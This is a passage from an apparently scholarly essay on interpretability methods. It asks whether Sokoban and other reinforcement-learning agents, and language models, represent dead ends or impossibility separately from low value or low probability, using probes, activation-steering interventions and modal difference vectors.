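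The control task needs adapting for Sokoban. Assigning a random label to each layout would be pointless, because the test layouts are new and no probe, however powerful, could know their labels. Control accuracy would always be about 50 per cent. The random labels have to belong to something that recurs across layouts, such as the square where the player is standing. (Lovering and colleagues instead scrambled the cells of their Hex boards.)

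*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to the whole method. It reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels for words, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, though other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that activations can themselves contain the information the control task requires, such as which word is present. Sokoban activations presumably contain the player's square, so low selectivity there wouldn't prove that the probe's accuracy came entirely from its own learning.

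High selectivity also does not rule out value as the explanation, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that a representation encodes the target property. Random labels break the connection with value as well as with solvability, so a probe that detects only value would still be highly selective for "unsolvable". It would probably also beat probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, since accurate value estimates come from training.

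### Value as a rival explanation

The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains another 10 for finishing the level. Its discount factor is 0.97. With 100 steps left, a board where it can't place any more boxes is worth about −3.2. A board where it will place the last box on the 30th step is worth about 2.6. A probe that separates these two boards may only be detecting the difference in value.

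McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. Testing on held-out positions doesn't help, because the accompanying property appears in them too.

Value can be decoded from activations throughout this agent. Probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on whole layers explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the critic's output. The researchers think these probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that almost fully determines the value. Probes given only one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2 per cent of the variation.

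Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value inside PPO agents that play Pong, mostly in one agent whose actor and critic were separate networks. One player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so a moment worth $v$ to one player is worth $-v$ to the other. This let them train a probe without labels, by training it to give opposite outputs for the two players' views of the same moment, with an extra term to stop it from always outputting 0. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes with the critic's output as the label.

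The method without labels found value in the late layers of the critic but not in the actor, where it picked up which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Both features also reverse when the players swap views, so they satisfy the rule as well as value does. The probes with labels did find value in the actor.

This was an early exploration with large gaps. Dumas and colleagues judged their probes from visualisations and did not measure their accuracy. The critic was also poor, and mostly predicted an even game until the ball had passed a player. A probe in the actor could therefore match it fairly well by detecting whether the ball had gone past. Still, the result agrees with what Garcin and colleagues found about actors, so probing the actor instead of the critic doesn't avoid the problem.

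#### Matching boards on value

One remedy is to compare solvable and unsolvable boards that have the same value estimate. The tester sorts the boards into narrow bands by the critic's output and keeps equal numbers of each kind in every band, so that value alone predicts solvability no better than guessing. If the actor is a separate network, the tester should also match the boards on the value that a probe can extract from the actor.

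However, matching can hide a real representation. An unsolvable board may have a high estimate because the network failed to detect that it was unsolvable. A tester who keeps many such boards has selected the network's mistakes, so a probe's failure on them is weak evidence about the other boards.

It is better to construct boards where the *correct* values match. Suppose that one box is stuck for good, but the agent can place the other three on steps 5, 10 and 15. With 100 steps left, this board is worth

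$$0.97^{4}+0.97^{9}+0.97^{14}-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{99}0.97^{k}\approx-0.88$$

A solvable board where the agent will place the last box on step 59 has nearly the same value:

$$11\times0.97^{58}-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{58}0.97^{k}\approx-0.90$$

The critic may get either one wrong, so the tester still has to check its estimates. But an agent that represents solvability correctly would now have no reason to value these boards differently.

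#### Comparing the probe with value alone

Another remedy is to train a second classifier on the value estimate alone and compare it with the full probe on the same boards. If the full probe does no better, there is no evidence of anything beyond value. Even if it does better, the advantage might come from something else that correlates with unsolvability, such as the number of boxes not yet on targets or the number of steps taken, so the second classifier should receive those as well. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gave its comparison classifier three measures of how long the run had lasted. It also checked its probing method on pure noise, on shuffled labels, and on a feature that contained the answer.

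*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a way to combine this with selectivity. It probed language models for whether a state from a chain of reasoning would lead to success, which depended partly on the state's position in the chain. The control probes were trained on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position, so they could use only position. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For Sokoban, the tester would shuffle the labels "solvable" and "unsolvable" among boards in the same value band.

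#### Removing the value direction

The tester can also delete value from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. If $v$ is the list of weights in a linear probe for value, the edited activations are

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

This makes that value probe give the same answer for every board. (A nonlinear probe wouldn't serve here, because it doesn't define a single direction to remove, as *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* notes.)

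Deleting what a linear probe uses to predict value often doesn't remove all the information about value. If one unit equals the value exactly and another equals it plus some noise, the probe will use only the first, and deleting that leaves the second intact. The tester has to keep training new probes and deleting what they use until a linear probe can no longer predict value, and then try a nonlinear probe, since value may still be encoded in a form that linear probes miss.

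If "unsolvable" is still detectable after these steps, the activations carry more than value information. If it is no longer detectable, the result is ambiguous. Unsolvability lowers value, so the network may encode the two partly along the same direction, and deleting value would then also damage the information about unsolvability.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a tester has 2,000 held-out boards, half of them unsolvable. The probe classifies 90 per cent correctly, and a classifier that sees only the value estimate gets 88 per cent. The 2-point difference looks negligible.

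The tester now sorts the boards into narrow value bands. A classifier that uses only value does best by giving every board in a band that band's more common label, so its 240 errors are the boards with the rarer label. The tester pairs each of these with a board from the same band that has the more common label, which gives 480 matched boards.

| Boards | Number | Value alone correct | Probe correct |
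|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 1,760 (88%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Matched on value | 480 | 240 (50%) | 360 (75%) |
| The rest | 1,520 | 1,520 (100%) | 1,440 (95%) |

On the matched boards the probe is ahead by 25 points, and its own score is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The overall comparison hid this lead because the probe also makes 80 errors on boards that are easy to classify by value. The tester should also train a fresh probe on matched boards, because a probe trained on the full set learns to rely on value and may underperform where value doesn't help.

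If the probe had scored close to 50 per cent on a new set of matched boards, the tester would have to conclude that its 90 per cent score came mostly from value. Even 75 per cent does not prove that the agent represents unsolvability. The other controls are still necessary because the probe's score might depend on something else, such as the number of misplaced boxes.

### The missing experiment

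Searches of the research literature found no probe trained on Sokoban dead ends, or on unsolvable states in any other game-playing agent trained by reinforcement learning. Existing Sokoban probes have other targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for the agent's plans, and the main probes Taufeeque and colleagues describe detect where the agent and the boxes will go, which box, target or action comes next, whether the agent is moving in a cycle, and the critic's output. The maze probe for a connection between start and goal comes closest, but it targets a property of the path, in a puzzle-solving network rather than an agent that can get stuck.

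The experiment seems feasible because Taufeeque and colleagues released their agent and tools, and exact solvers for small boards are easy to write. Until someone runs it, claims that such agents represent dead ends separately from low value have no direct support from probing.

### Present is not the same as used

A probe that passes every control shows that the activations contain information about solvability beyond what value provides, but not that the agent uses it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) probed an agent that plays many games, some of which offer several ways to reach the goal. The number of ways was clearly detectable in the part of the network that processes the goal, but the next part did not receive it. Any decision that depended on that number would have to happen in the first part. A tester who probed only the first part could easily have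 assumed that the agent used the number in everything it did.

A probe's failure to detect a concept is also hard to interpret. On the smallest board Hammersborg and Strümke used, the agent learned to play what they regard as ideal chess, yet their probes detected only weakly whether its king was in check. The agent may not have needed that information, or may have encoded it in a way that a linear probe can't extract.

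An accurate probe can still identify the wrong activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the Sokoban agent's network directly and found the groups of units that store its plan. Earlier probes had given weight to those units, but also to others that only correlated with them. A probe for "unsolvable" could likewise succeed by relying on activations that don't influence the agent's next move.

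## Changing internal representations to see whether behaviour follows

An intervention tests whether the agent uses the information that a probe has found, and so applies Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes. If a direction in the activations represents "this route is blocked", adding it when the route is open should make the agent turn away, and removing it when the route is blocked should make the agent head towards the obstacle.

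Almost any large change to a network will alter its behaviour somehow, so the tester has to write down in advance which behaviour should change and how. Adding random vectors of the same size as the edit shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. The agent should also stay competent at everything else. If it wanders about instead of finishing the level by a longer route, the edit may only have damaged it.

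A high success rate isn't enough to show why an agent acts as it does, either. Taufeeque and colleagues could change their Sokoban agent's next move in 99.7 per cent of cases by overwriting the channels that carry the chosen action to the output. Because this overrides a move the network has already chosen, it shows where the decision is encoded but not the reasons for it.

### Reading a plan from the activations

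*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* combines probes with interventions. Its agent plays Sokoban levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent trained for 250 million steps without a built-in model of the game or search procedure.

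The researchers trained probes to give each square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or NEVER. One set of probes predicts the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, and another predicts the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. NEVER means that the move or push won't happen before the episode ends. The correct labels come from watching the rest of the episode. Probes that read only the 32 numbers for a single square have just 160 weights, yet they did far better than probes on the raw board. The labels usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

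The routes grow over several ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces one with another. In one level, the arrows first show a box going down a corridor where it would shut the agent out. A few ticks later, they show it taking a longer route that works. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows changed to show another route.

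Extra time improves these plans. Making the agent stand still for five steps gives it 15 more ticks, and the decoded plan comes closer to what the agent eventually does. The most relevant test used levels with one box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, though it is the obvious first move. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14.

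In the examples with the longest corridor, the decoded plan starts with the fatal push. Meanwhile, another path grows backwards from the far box. When it reaches the mouth of the corridor, it needs the square that the push would fill, and the plan changes. The agent can therefore avoid a dead end because two parts of its plan compete for the same square, without representing the result of the push as a dead end. (It may have such a representation as well, but these probes weren't looking for one.)

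### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the plan drives behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the agent itself had to choose a route, and in the other half it had to choose one for a box. Left alone, it took the short route. A probe's weights for a label form a vector $w$, and the intervention adds that vector to the activations $g$ of a chosen square:

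$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w$$

The researchers added the NEVER vector to squares on the short route and an arrow vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, they repeated everything with vectors from untrained random probes, scaled to a similar size.

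| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly do more than disturb the network, and the agent still finishes the level. But the random results vary widely, which makes their averages less reassuring. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five random probes had an average of 27.8 points and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of them must have sent the agent the long way in more than half the levels. With only two routes available, anything that steers the agent away from the short one is likely to send it down the other. Levels with three or four routes would be a stricter test, because the tester could predict which one the agent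 should take.

The researchers also compared copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read the plan, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had five steps to think. This fits the idea that the agent uses the plan, but many abilities improve together during training.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar intervention on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Instead of adding a whole vector, they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$:

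$$h'=h+\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p)}{p\cdot p}\,p$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the probe's weights for the chosen direction. With $\alpha=30$, the edit raises an output of 12 to 30 and leaves an output of 35 unchanged. The agent then moved the box in the chosen direction 49.3 per cent of the time. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent in the handmade levels of the other study. The two studies used different agents, levels and editing methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

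Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their edits seemed to fail when the resulting push would create an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall that it would later have to leave. If that is right, something in the network blocks edits that steer the agent into dead ends, and that mechanism is the first place to look for a representation of impossibility.

The evidence for it is thin, though. They also scored an edit as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a dead end, and the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent. But three independent attempts that each work 49.3 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in

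$$1-0.507^3\approx0.87$$

of cases, so the rise doesn't show that dead ends explain the failures. A solver could sort the edits into those that would make the board unsolvable and those that would only cost time, and the tester could then compare the two success rates. The researchers also suggest another explanation for the failures. They edited only one square, so the activations for the rest of the board still held the old plan.

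### "Will not" and "cannot"

NEVER is the label closest to impossibility in these studies, but it marks any square the agent will not enter from then on, whether or not it could. These squares include walls and floor the agent can't reach, but also an empty corner it has no reason to visit and a square it has just crossed for the last time.

The interventions relied on the breadth of NEVER, which covers every square the agent can't reach as well as the reachable squares it never steps on. The short route was open, and the agent would have taken it without the intervention. Adding the NEVER vector helped keep the agent off that route, as we would expect if the vector meant "blocked", "not worth it" or "not part of the plan". A probe trained to separate NEVER from the four arrows learns what reachable and unreachable NEVER squares have in common, and its training doesn't require it to distinguish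 them.

### An experiment to separate them

The remedy is to compare squares that are all NEVER. Suppose the last box can reach its target only through one passage. On a *sealed* board, something blocks the passage. On a *tolled* board, the passage is open, but the agent loses 12.1 points on one of its squares. An agent that plays well stays out of the passage on both boards.

The toll is chosen to match the values as well. Take the rewards and discount of the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, with 100 steps left. If the agent would pay the toll on step 5 and place the box on step 10, going through is worth

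$$11\times0.97^{9}-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{9}0.97^{k}-12.1\times0.97^{4}\approx-3.22$$

Walking about until time runs out is worth about −3.17 on either board, so the passage is almost equally unattractive in both cases, even though it is impossible in only one.

1. Train an agent on levels that include toll squares and varying rewards for finishing, with both visible on the board. Some levels should have a sealed passage.
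2. Record the activations in the passage on sealed, tolled and otherwise identical open boards. Use squares a little way from the obstacle or toll, so that its appearance alone doesn't explain the result.
3. Subtract the average for open boards from the average for sealed boards to get a "sealed" vector. Make a "tolled" vector in the same way.
4. Add each vector to the passage of new open boards, and vary the reward for finishing.

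The predictions assume that the tester has first found the smallest dose of each vector that keeps the agent out at the ordinary reward.

| Added to the open passage | Reward of 10 for finishing | Reward of 40 for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a random vector of the same size | Goes through | Goes through |
| "Tolled" vector | Stays out | Goes through |
| "Sealed" vector, if the agent represents impossibility | Stays out | Stays out |
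| "Sealed" vector, if it only marks the passage as unattractive | Stays out | Goes through |

The published kind of NEVER vector should go through the same test. If the agent enters NEVER squares when the reward rises, its avoidance behaves like a choice that the network can revise. If it stays out however high the reward, the network may treat NEVER squares much as it treats walls.

A "sealed" vector could still only signal that a wall is nearby. The tester should therefore derive it from some kinds of obstacle, such as walls and stuck boxes, and test it on another, such as a bend where the agent can't get behind the box to turn it. When a passage really is sealed, subtracting the vector from the agent's internal representation should make the agent push the box towards the obstacle. To meet the recombination requirement, the vector should also affect a different decision, such as which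 of two targets the agent chooses for a box.

### How the network drops a blocked route

In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights directly. Its three layers have 96 channels in all, and each channel holds one number for every square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. The researchers call 59 of the 96 channels "path channels" because together they hold the plan. When they stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. The same change lowered it by 10.5 per cent when made to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when made to a random 37 of the path channels.

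Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, copy a high number to the neighbouring square in the direction of travel, and others copy it backwards. Repeated copying draws a route across the board, one square at a time.

At a wall, the network puts a negative number in the path channel. The same kernels carry it back along the route, weakening each move that led to the wall. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target went up and right from a fork and hit a wall. The negative signal spread back towards the fork, and the other branch replaced the blocked one. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on moves from 512 levels. It kept the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in the channels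 for moves within about ten steps.

This is stronger evidence than the NEVER probes provide. The negative signal starts at real obstacles and spreads to moves that nothing blocks directly. Reversing it produces the specific mistake we would expect if the network no longer represented a wall. Someone with an undemanding standard could say that the network represents the route as unworkable.

However, the network also uses negative signals where nothing is wrong. They stop a route from running past its target and let competing routes suppress each other, so a good route can fade because another is slightly stronger. The researchers think this competition partly explains the lower figure of 48.9 per cent. A negative number in a path channel therefore means something closer to "no move here" than "no way through", and it concerns one move on one route. The study doesn't identify any signal that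 combines these numbers into "this box can't reach a target" or "this level can't be solved".

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a Q function, which estimates the return from each action in each state. But the numbers in the channels don't follow the training rewards, so the comparison doesn't establish that the pruning is ordinary value-like behaviour. In one test, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, although each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner. The path channels therefore hold a preference between moves that differs from an estimate of reward, but that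 preference is not a record of what is possible.

Restoring a blocked route could help show whether the network keeps any record of why it dropped that route. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* shows five levels where the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the new route in three levels. In the other two it stayed the same, but the old plan still worked, so the agent took only a few extra steps. Opening a route after every other one has closed would be more informative.

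### Walking in circles

The Sokoban agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which looks like giving up, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles occur in the first few steps of a level and give the network time to improve its plan. The accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 points at similar times outside them. Forcing the agent to stand still for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed the path it had taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

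The same agent also walks in circles until time runs out when a level has become unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues say it does this when it "sees" that the level is locked. They may be right, but the agent could also be circling because it has no route left to carry out. It has no action for ending the level, and on a locked board with nothing left to gain, every way of passing the time earns the same reward.

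Extra thinking time can help distinguish the two kinds of circling, since it should shorten the early kind but not the late kind. A further test could be to add the "sealed" vector to the only open passage on a solvable board, which should make the agent circle until time runs out, however many idle steps it gets beforehand. The result would still need to be compared with the effect of the "tolled" vector, because any edit that leaves the agent without a plan might do the same.

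### Changing what an agent seeks

Other interventions have targeted preferences in the everyday sense. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. They could draw the mouse towards places they chose by changing the activations in these channels, although their control was partial.

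This intervention changes which places attract the agent but not which places it can reach. It also adds another possible reason for ignoring a prize, which is that the network no longer registers it. If an edit removes the signal for the cheese, the mouse may walk past cheese it could easily reach, even though it neither estimates that the cheese is worthless nor represents it as out of reach. A tester who sees an agent ignore an unreachable prize should check that the network still registers the prize.

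An attempt to change the goals of a Craftax agent was less successful. A researcher trained a network with about 5 million weights for a billion steps on the full game, then trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observation, because the scene and the inventory usually make the next sensible goal obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

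To test changes to the weights, the researcher then trained copies of the agent further, each with a single reward, such as for killing cows or placing stone on water. Transferring only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights from a copy into the original agent made it do about as well on the new task as the fully retrained copy. The researcher could usually combine the weights for two tasks, and the agent then pursued both.

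The researcher interprets the agent as having separate reflexes for particular goals and no general planning ability that could be redirected to a new goal. That seems reasonable, but the transplanted weights came from new training, so they show how little has to change to create a preference, without showing that the original agent already represented that goal.

### Duplicate representations and effects through value

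An edit that doesn't change behaviour is weak evidence that a representation is missing, because a network may store the same information in several places. The Sokoban network has 20 channels for box moves, although boxes move in only four directions. Some of the duplicates help a route spread faster across the board, and others keep distant moves separate from imminent ones. Erasing one channel may leave the same information in the others. Testers erasing "unreachable" should therefore remove it from every layer, then train new probes to check that it is gone.

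An edit may change behaviour by changing the network's value estimate. The vector for "sealed", for example, might turn the agent away by lowering the network's estimate of future reward. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic may compute its estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the value estimate is a consequence of the plan, and editing the plan will change it too. A shift in the critic's output after an edit would then not prove that value caused the change in behaviour.

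Two further edits can help to separate these possibilities. The first adds the "sealed" vector to the activations after removing its component along the direction that a probe uses to predict value. The second changes only value, by as much as the original edit did. If the agent still avoids the passage after the first edit but goes through it after the second, value probably isn't responsible. If the second edit works as well as the original, a low value estimate is enough to explain the avoidance. If neither edit makes the agent avoid the passage, "sealed" and value may share a direction, which is also a problem in probing.

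## Whether language models represent impossibility apart from low probability

Training teaches a language model to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers often convert the probability of a phrase into its surprisal:

$$S=-\log P(\text{phrase}\mid\text{preceding text})$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in 100 gives a surprisal of 4.6, and 1 in a million gives 13.8.

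A low probability is as hard to interpret as a low value estimate, because a language model may give the same probability to a sentence about an unusual event as to one about an impossible event. Some impossible things are even highly predictable in text. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from his fire-breathing "dragon". A test of whether a model represents impossibility therefore has to distinguish impossibility from other causes of low probability.

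### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

Hu and colleagues wrote 70 phrases about everyday actions, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each one a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. Improbable endings describe something unusual, impossible endings break a law of nature, and inconceivable endings make no literal sense. The researchers asked 149 people to sort the completed phrases into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

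| Category | Example ending | Answers that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly distinguished the impossible events from the inconceivable ones even though their likelihood ratings for the two did not differ significantly, so they can't have been sorting by judged likelihood alone.

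The researchers then measured the surprisal of each ending in five language models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters (learned weights). In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. The order held after they adjusted for how common the endings were. A baseline that only counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text couldn't separate the four categories, so the language models had evidently learned more than which words occur together.

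But a model with a single scale of unlikeliness would produce the same order. Hu and colleagues illustrate such a scale with thresholds of one in a hundred for improbable events, one in a million for impossible ones and one in a trillion for inconceivable ones. The alternative is a difference in kind, as when a program asked for the square root of "dog" reports an error instead of returning a very small number. Hu and colleagues think that a single scale best explains the models' behaviour and that people probably do something more like reporting an error, though their experiments don't settle either point.

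### When the impossible word fits the context

Possible events tend to be typical, and the words that describe them tend to be related in meaning. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separates possibility, typicality and relatedness. Its impossible sentences give an inanimate thing a role that only a living one can fill. In one set, the cure for a disease "was discovered by" the doctor, the patient, the guest, the medication or the stamp. The doctor is typical and related to the context, the patient is atypical but related, and the guest is atypical and unrelated. The medication and the stamp are both impossible, but only "medication" is related.

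A model passes a comparison if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Each English comparison used 154 pairs. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the range across all 40 models whose scores the researchers list.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Gemma-2-9B correct | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
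| doctor | stamp | 100% | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 93.5% | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 97.4% | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 72.9% | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 74.8% | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8% | 16.8–42.6% |

The last four rows compare an atypical but possible event with an impossible one. Gemma-2-9B is right about three quarters of the time when both endings are related to the context or neither is. Its accuracy rises to 97.4 per cent when only the possible ending is related and falls to 16.8 per cent when only the impossible one is. Its probabilities therefore reflect possibility, or at least plausibility, to some extent, but relatedness has a much stronger effect on them. A test in Mandarin gave similar results.

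Larger models and longer training didn't help. Michaelov and colleagues followed the Pythia family of models through training. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 92.3 per cent on pairs like "doctor" and "medication", but fell from 45.8 to 29.0 per cent on pairs like "guest" and "medication".

A model that gives a high probability to "medication" after "disease" may still be predicting text well. The researchers tested only base models, which haven't been further trained to answer questions, and they didn't ask the models what could happen. The results show that sentence probability is a poor measure of what a model represents about possibility, but they don't show whether the model's activations contain a better one.

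### Modal difference vectors

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for that information in the activations. They took pairs of sentences from the *Shades of Zero* materials, for example one about baking a cake inside an oven and one about baking it inside a freezer. They recorded the model's activations at the full stop of each sentence, subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs:

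$$\bar v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{probable}}-h_i^{\text{impossible}}\right)$$

The result is a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair of sentences, they calculated $h\cdot\bar v$ for each and labelled the one with the higher result "probable". They made a separate vector for each pair of categories, using the layer that worked best on held-out sentence pairs.

They then tested the vectors on sentences from three other studies. One set included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. Another paired sentences that used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The third was the set from which *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* took its English sentences.

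In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors on average matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction these sets allowed. They also beat random directions and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probability better separated probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

The vectors remained reliable both when the impossible word fitted the context and when the two sentences contained the same words in a different order. Principal components failed on the reordered sentences but also did well when the impossible word fitted the context, so passing that test doesn't require a direction built from modal categories.

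Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerged in a consistent order across model sizes, successive layers, and stages in the training of one model. The vectors first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable sentences from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones. The distinction between improbable and impossible sentences, which young children also find difficult, came last.

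#### Agreement with people

The researchers also used three of the vectors to predict how people would classify each sentence. They fitted a simple statistical model to all the sentences but one, predicted the answers for that one, and repeated this for every sentence. The predictions were more accurate than predictions based on sentence probability. The table shows some examples from Gemma-2-9B, with the predicted and actual shares of people who called each event possible.

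| Event | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes five hours from five years, but the vectors do. They also place five days, on which people disagreed, between the two.

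### Why outputs and activations disagree

These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. The probability of a sentence combines everything that helps to predict text, including relatedness, word frequency and typicality. A modal difference vector isolates one direction in the activations. Both studies tested Gemma-2-9B, so the model can assign a higher probability to an impossible sentence than to a possible one even if its activations distinguish the two.

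The studies also use "impossible" differently. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) uses the word to refer to how hard a sentence is to parse. Michaelov and colleagues classify a stamp that discovers a cure as impossible, whereas Lepori and colleagues classify it as inconceivable. The vectors' success on such sentences therefore concerns the easy distinction that emerges first. Only one of the three test sets, the one with the biological examples, provides evidence that the vector for improbable and impossible events carries over to new material.

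Having a concept of impossibility doesn't require a model's text predictions to follow what is possible. A person who finishes the sentence about the wizard with "dragon" hasn't forgotten that dragons don't exist. But an internal direction that influences nothing isn't enough either, under the criterion of recombination and a causal role. The model needs a representation that affects its behaviour where possibility matters, for instance when someone asks whether a plan could work. (On Dennett's view, a pattern of good answers to such questions would be enough by itself.)

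### Unlikely sentences and unlikely events

A vector that does better than sentence probability may still only measure how likely the *event* is. This is a serious possibility for Hu and colleagues' endings, because the improbable ones weren't very improbable. People gave them an average rating of 45.6, against 5.0 for the impossible ones, so a vector that tracked only likelihood would separate the two categories even if the model didn't represent impossibility.

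Lepori and colleagues found that the vector that separates improbable from impossible events correlated with people's ratings of likelihood, as well as with how easy a sentence was to imagine, how much sense it made and how grammatical it was. The vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events is harder to explain by judged likelihood, because people rated those two categories as similarly likely. That vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence was to imagine.

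Another result suggests that there is more than one scale. When people sorted events into all four categories, removing any one of the three vectors made predictions of their answers significantly worse. If all three vectors measured the same quantity in the same way, removing one should have made little difference. But a network can encode a single quantity along a curve, which several straight directions would describe better than one. When people only had to say whether an event was possible or impossible, removing one vector made no significant difference.

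Matching would help here, as it does with value estimates. Compare these two events:

- A fair coin lands heads 100 times in 100 tosses.
- A fair coin lands heads 101 times in 100 tosses.

In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of 100 heads is $2^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$, while 101 heads are impossible. A scale of likelihood that rounds tiny numbers to zero would treat the two alike. A vector that separated many such pairs of improbable and impossible events, drawn from different subjects and matched for surprisal, would be much better evidence that a model represents impossibility.

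### Do the vectors affect what a model writes?

Lepori and colleagues did a preliminary test of whether the vectors affect what a model writes, using two models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. They wrote 30 sentence openings, added a vector to the activations at every position, and let the model continue. For "Someone fed the child with a", the unaltered Gemma-2-2B continued with a spoon or a bottle of milk. Its continuations included a song and a video game with the vector for impossible events, and a smile with the vector for inconceivable events.

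Other results were less convincing. For a sentence about measuring furniture, the "impossible" suggestions included a laser, which is a good way to measure it. For one about destroying a building, they included a car and the number 9.

The researchers measured the overall effect by using the unaltered model to calculate the surprisal of the new text. Surprisal was lowest without any vector and generally rose from the improbable vector to the impossible one to the inconceivable one. This result can't distinguish impossibility from low probability, because surprisal only measures how improbable the text is. Damage to the network could also raise surprisal, and the only baseline was the model with no intervention.

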